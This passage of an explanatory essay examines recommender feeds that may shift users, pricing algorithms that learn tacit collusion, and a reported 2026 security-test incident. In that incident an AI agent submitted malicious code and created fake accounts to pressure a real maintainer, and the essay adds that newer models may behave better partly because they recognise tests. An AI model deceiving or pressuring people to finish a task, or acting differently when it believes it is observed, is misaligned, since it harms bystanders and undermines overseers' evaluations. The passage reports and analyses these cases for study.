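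Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes, reposts and comments as posts in the other feed, so a ranker that predicts immediate reactions could have promoted the same activists to users whose opinions never changed. The result therefore isn't evidence that the algorithm learned to change opinions because doing so increased its score, and it doesn't meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering.

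The published ranking formula has no term for how a user will behave next month, so it resembles an agent with γ = 0. The company that runs it may look further ahead. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test rival rankings to find the ones that keep users coming back. If a ranking shifts people's tastes in a way that brings them back, engineers may choose it without knowing why it did well. This selection is much slower and cruder than reinforcement learning, but it could favour rankings that change people's tastes.

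*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Its five alternative rankings promoted content such as posts that appeal to both sides or news from reliable sources. Compared with the ordinary feeds, these rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small, whereas a ranking that made users less polarized should lose a lot of engagement if polarizing them were very profitable.

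On X, then, less divisive posts did not reduce the time users spent on the platform. The experiment is weak evidence on whether changing people makes them worth more to a platform, because the rankings changed both the posts and, very slightly, the people. A platform could separate the two effects by randomly assigning users to feeds that leave one group more polarized than the other, then showing both groups the same feed and comparing how much they use it. The first feeds would have to shift users much further than Stray and colleagues' rankings did.

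### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Pricing software has a simpler objective than a feed, since its owner usually wants profit and rewards the program for it. The software doesn't need to change what customers want. When several sellers use such programs, each program can learn that cutting its price leads the others to cut theirs.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, demonstrated this in a simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers each use Q-learning, the method that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their recommender. Every round, each program sees both prices from the previous round and picks one of 15 prices. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future profit from choosing price a after last round's prices s. It then updates that estimate:

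new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + γ × best Q(s′, ·)]

Here s′ is the pair of prices just charged, best Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate for the next round, and α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The programs try prices at random at first, then do so less and less often. They can't send messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

Each unit costs the sellers 1. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92. The programs usually settled on prices in between, with profits 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

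To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival responded with a price cut of its own, and over the next several rounds both returned to roughly their old prices. The demand formula for this market shows why the threat works. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.338 a round. A seller that undercuts as profitably as possible earns 0.412, but if both then charge the competitive price for one round, each earns 0.223. With γ = 0.95, the first two rounds are worth

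keeping the price: 0.338 + (0.95 × 0.338) ≈ 0.659

undercutting: 0.412 + (0.95 × 0.223) ≈ 0.624

One round of punishment is enough to make undercutting a mistake. If γ were 0, undercutting would always be the better choice, because 0.412 is more than 0.338.

Having more sellers reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Profits were 64 percent of the way to the monopoly level with three sellers and 56 percent with four. From the sellers' point of view, the programs aren't hacking their reward. But customers pay the higher prices, and the reward doesn't account for their interests.

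### Fuel stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (released in 2020, published in a journal in 2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same pattern among German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations have to report price changes to the authorities, so the researchers had detailed records, but they didn't know which stations had bought the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals.

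Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because profits are already rising. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, assuming that a head office's decision doesn't depend on conditions at one station.

In the 2020 version, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by 9 percent on average, but only where it had competitors nearby. The comparison between pairs of neighbouring stations is more revealing:

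| Stations using the software | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| A station with no local competitor | No increase |
| One of two competing stations | No increase |
| Both competing stations | +28% |

If the gains had come only from better demand prediction, a station without competitors should have gained too. Margins also started rising only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would make sense if the programs needed time to learn to respond to each other. The increase is in the margin, not the price, so a station earning 8 cents a litre would earn a little over 10.

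No other evidence from a deployed system matches a multi-agent simulation so closely. But Assad and colleagues observed only prices, not the programs that set them. The software belongs to private companies, so outsiders cannot make a program undercut a competitor and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulation. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or their makers may have written a rule with the same effect.

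In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay showed that even simple pricing rules can raise prices when one seller's software reacts faster than its rivals can. A rival gains little from a price cut that the software will match within minutes, so it has less reason to make one. This explanation fits the higher margins, but it fits the year-long delay less clearly.

### Would the simulated result survive in real markets?

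Economists also disagree about whether Q-learning is a realistic threat. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behavior stabilized. A seller that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. A company could train its program in a simulated market first, but the program would then face real rivals that behave differently from the simulated ones. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

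The learning method also affects prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what they would have earned at other prices. The second kind set prices much closer to competitive levels. A program that never calculates the gain from undercutting may keep its price high because it hasn't discovered that gain, rather than because rivals would punish a price cut.

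*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves that prices can get close to the monopoly level even if neither seller punishes the other. One seller uses a standard learning method, and the other chooses a pricing policy that does well against that method but ignores the first seller's current price. A regulator that looked only for punishment would miss this. Collusion may be harder in real markets, though, because sellers often use different kinds of program, and the language-model sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* failed to coordinate with simpler programs.

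The German results don't depend on the outcome of this debate. Margins rose where competing stations both adopted the software, whether or not it used Q-learning. How far the simulation explains the increase remains uncertain.

### An agent that put pressure on a stranger

An autonomous agent may also try to influence a person who stands in the way of its task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. As in the Hugging Face incident, the test involved people who had not agreed to take part. The institute said no harm resulted.

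*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, so it doesn't seem to have attacked simply because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Simple ignorance of right and wrong doesn't seem to explain the attacks either, since the model often described such an attack as harmful when the investigators asked it separately. In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

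Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. Their better behaviour may partly result from treating the replays as tests, in which case they might act differently in situations they treat as real.

The case is strong evidence that an agent can use deception against a real person to complete a task, but only weak evidence about why, because the replays don't connect the behaviour to any particular reward in training. The model may have learned that removing obstacles leads to success, or it may have followed patterns in text about real attacks. Investigators would need to compare versions of the model from different stages of training to distinguish between these explanations.

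### What outsiders can't see

A company that publishes its code can still leave out the parts that matter most. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 points where the working system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and they became harder in 2025, when X gave its language model Grok a role in both. For example, the published code applies a multiplier of 0.75 to the scores of posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, but X can use a different number in the live system.

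The lack of an untreated comparison group is just as serious. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76 percent of participants were already using the algorithmic feed when they joined. Switching it off for seven weeks can't show what they would have been like if they had never used it. The chronological feed also can't show what X would be like without the algorithm because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people may have learned to write the kinds of posts that the algorithm promotes. ChatGPT is even harder to study because people decide how much to use it and what to tell it.

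Serious harm to individuals is especially hard to trace. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day may already be lonely or ill, and the chatbot may make the problem worse, relieve it or do neither. A transcript can show that a model encouraged a delusion, but not whether the delusion would have developed anyway. The states suing OpenAI may be able to win without establishing what caused the harm or which reward, if any, produced the replies, because their main claim concerns what the company told the public about safety.

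The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, lets approved researchers request platforms' non-public data, and Bekavac and Mayer think these requests may extend to code. To trace an effect on users back to a reward, researchers would also need the weights in use at the time and the results of the trials that led the company to choose them.
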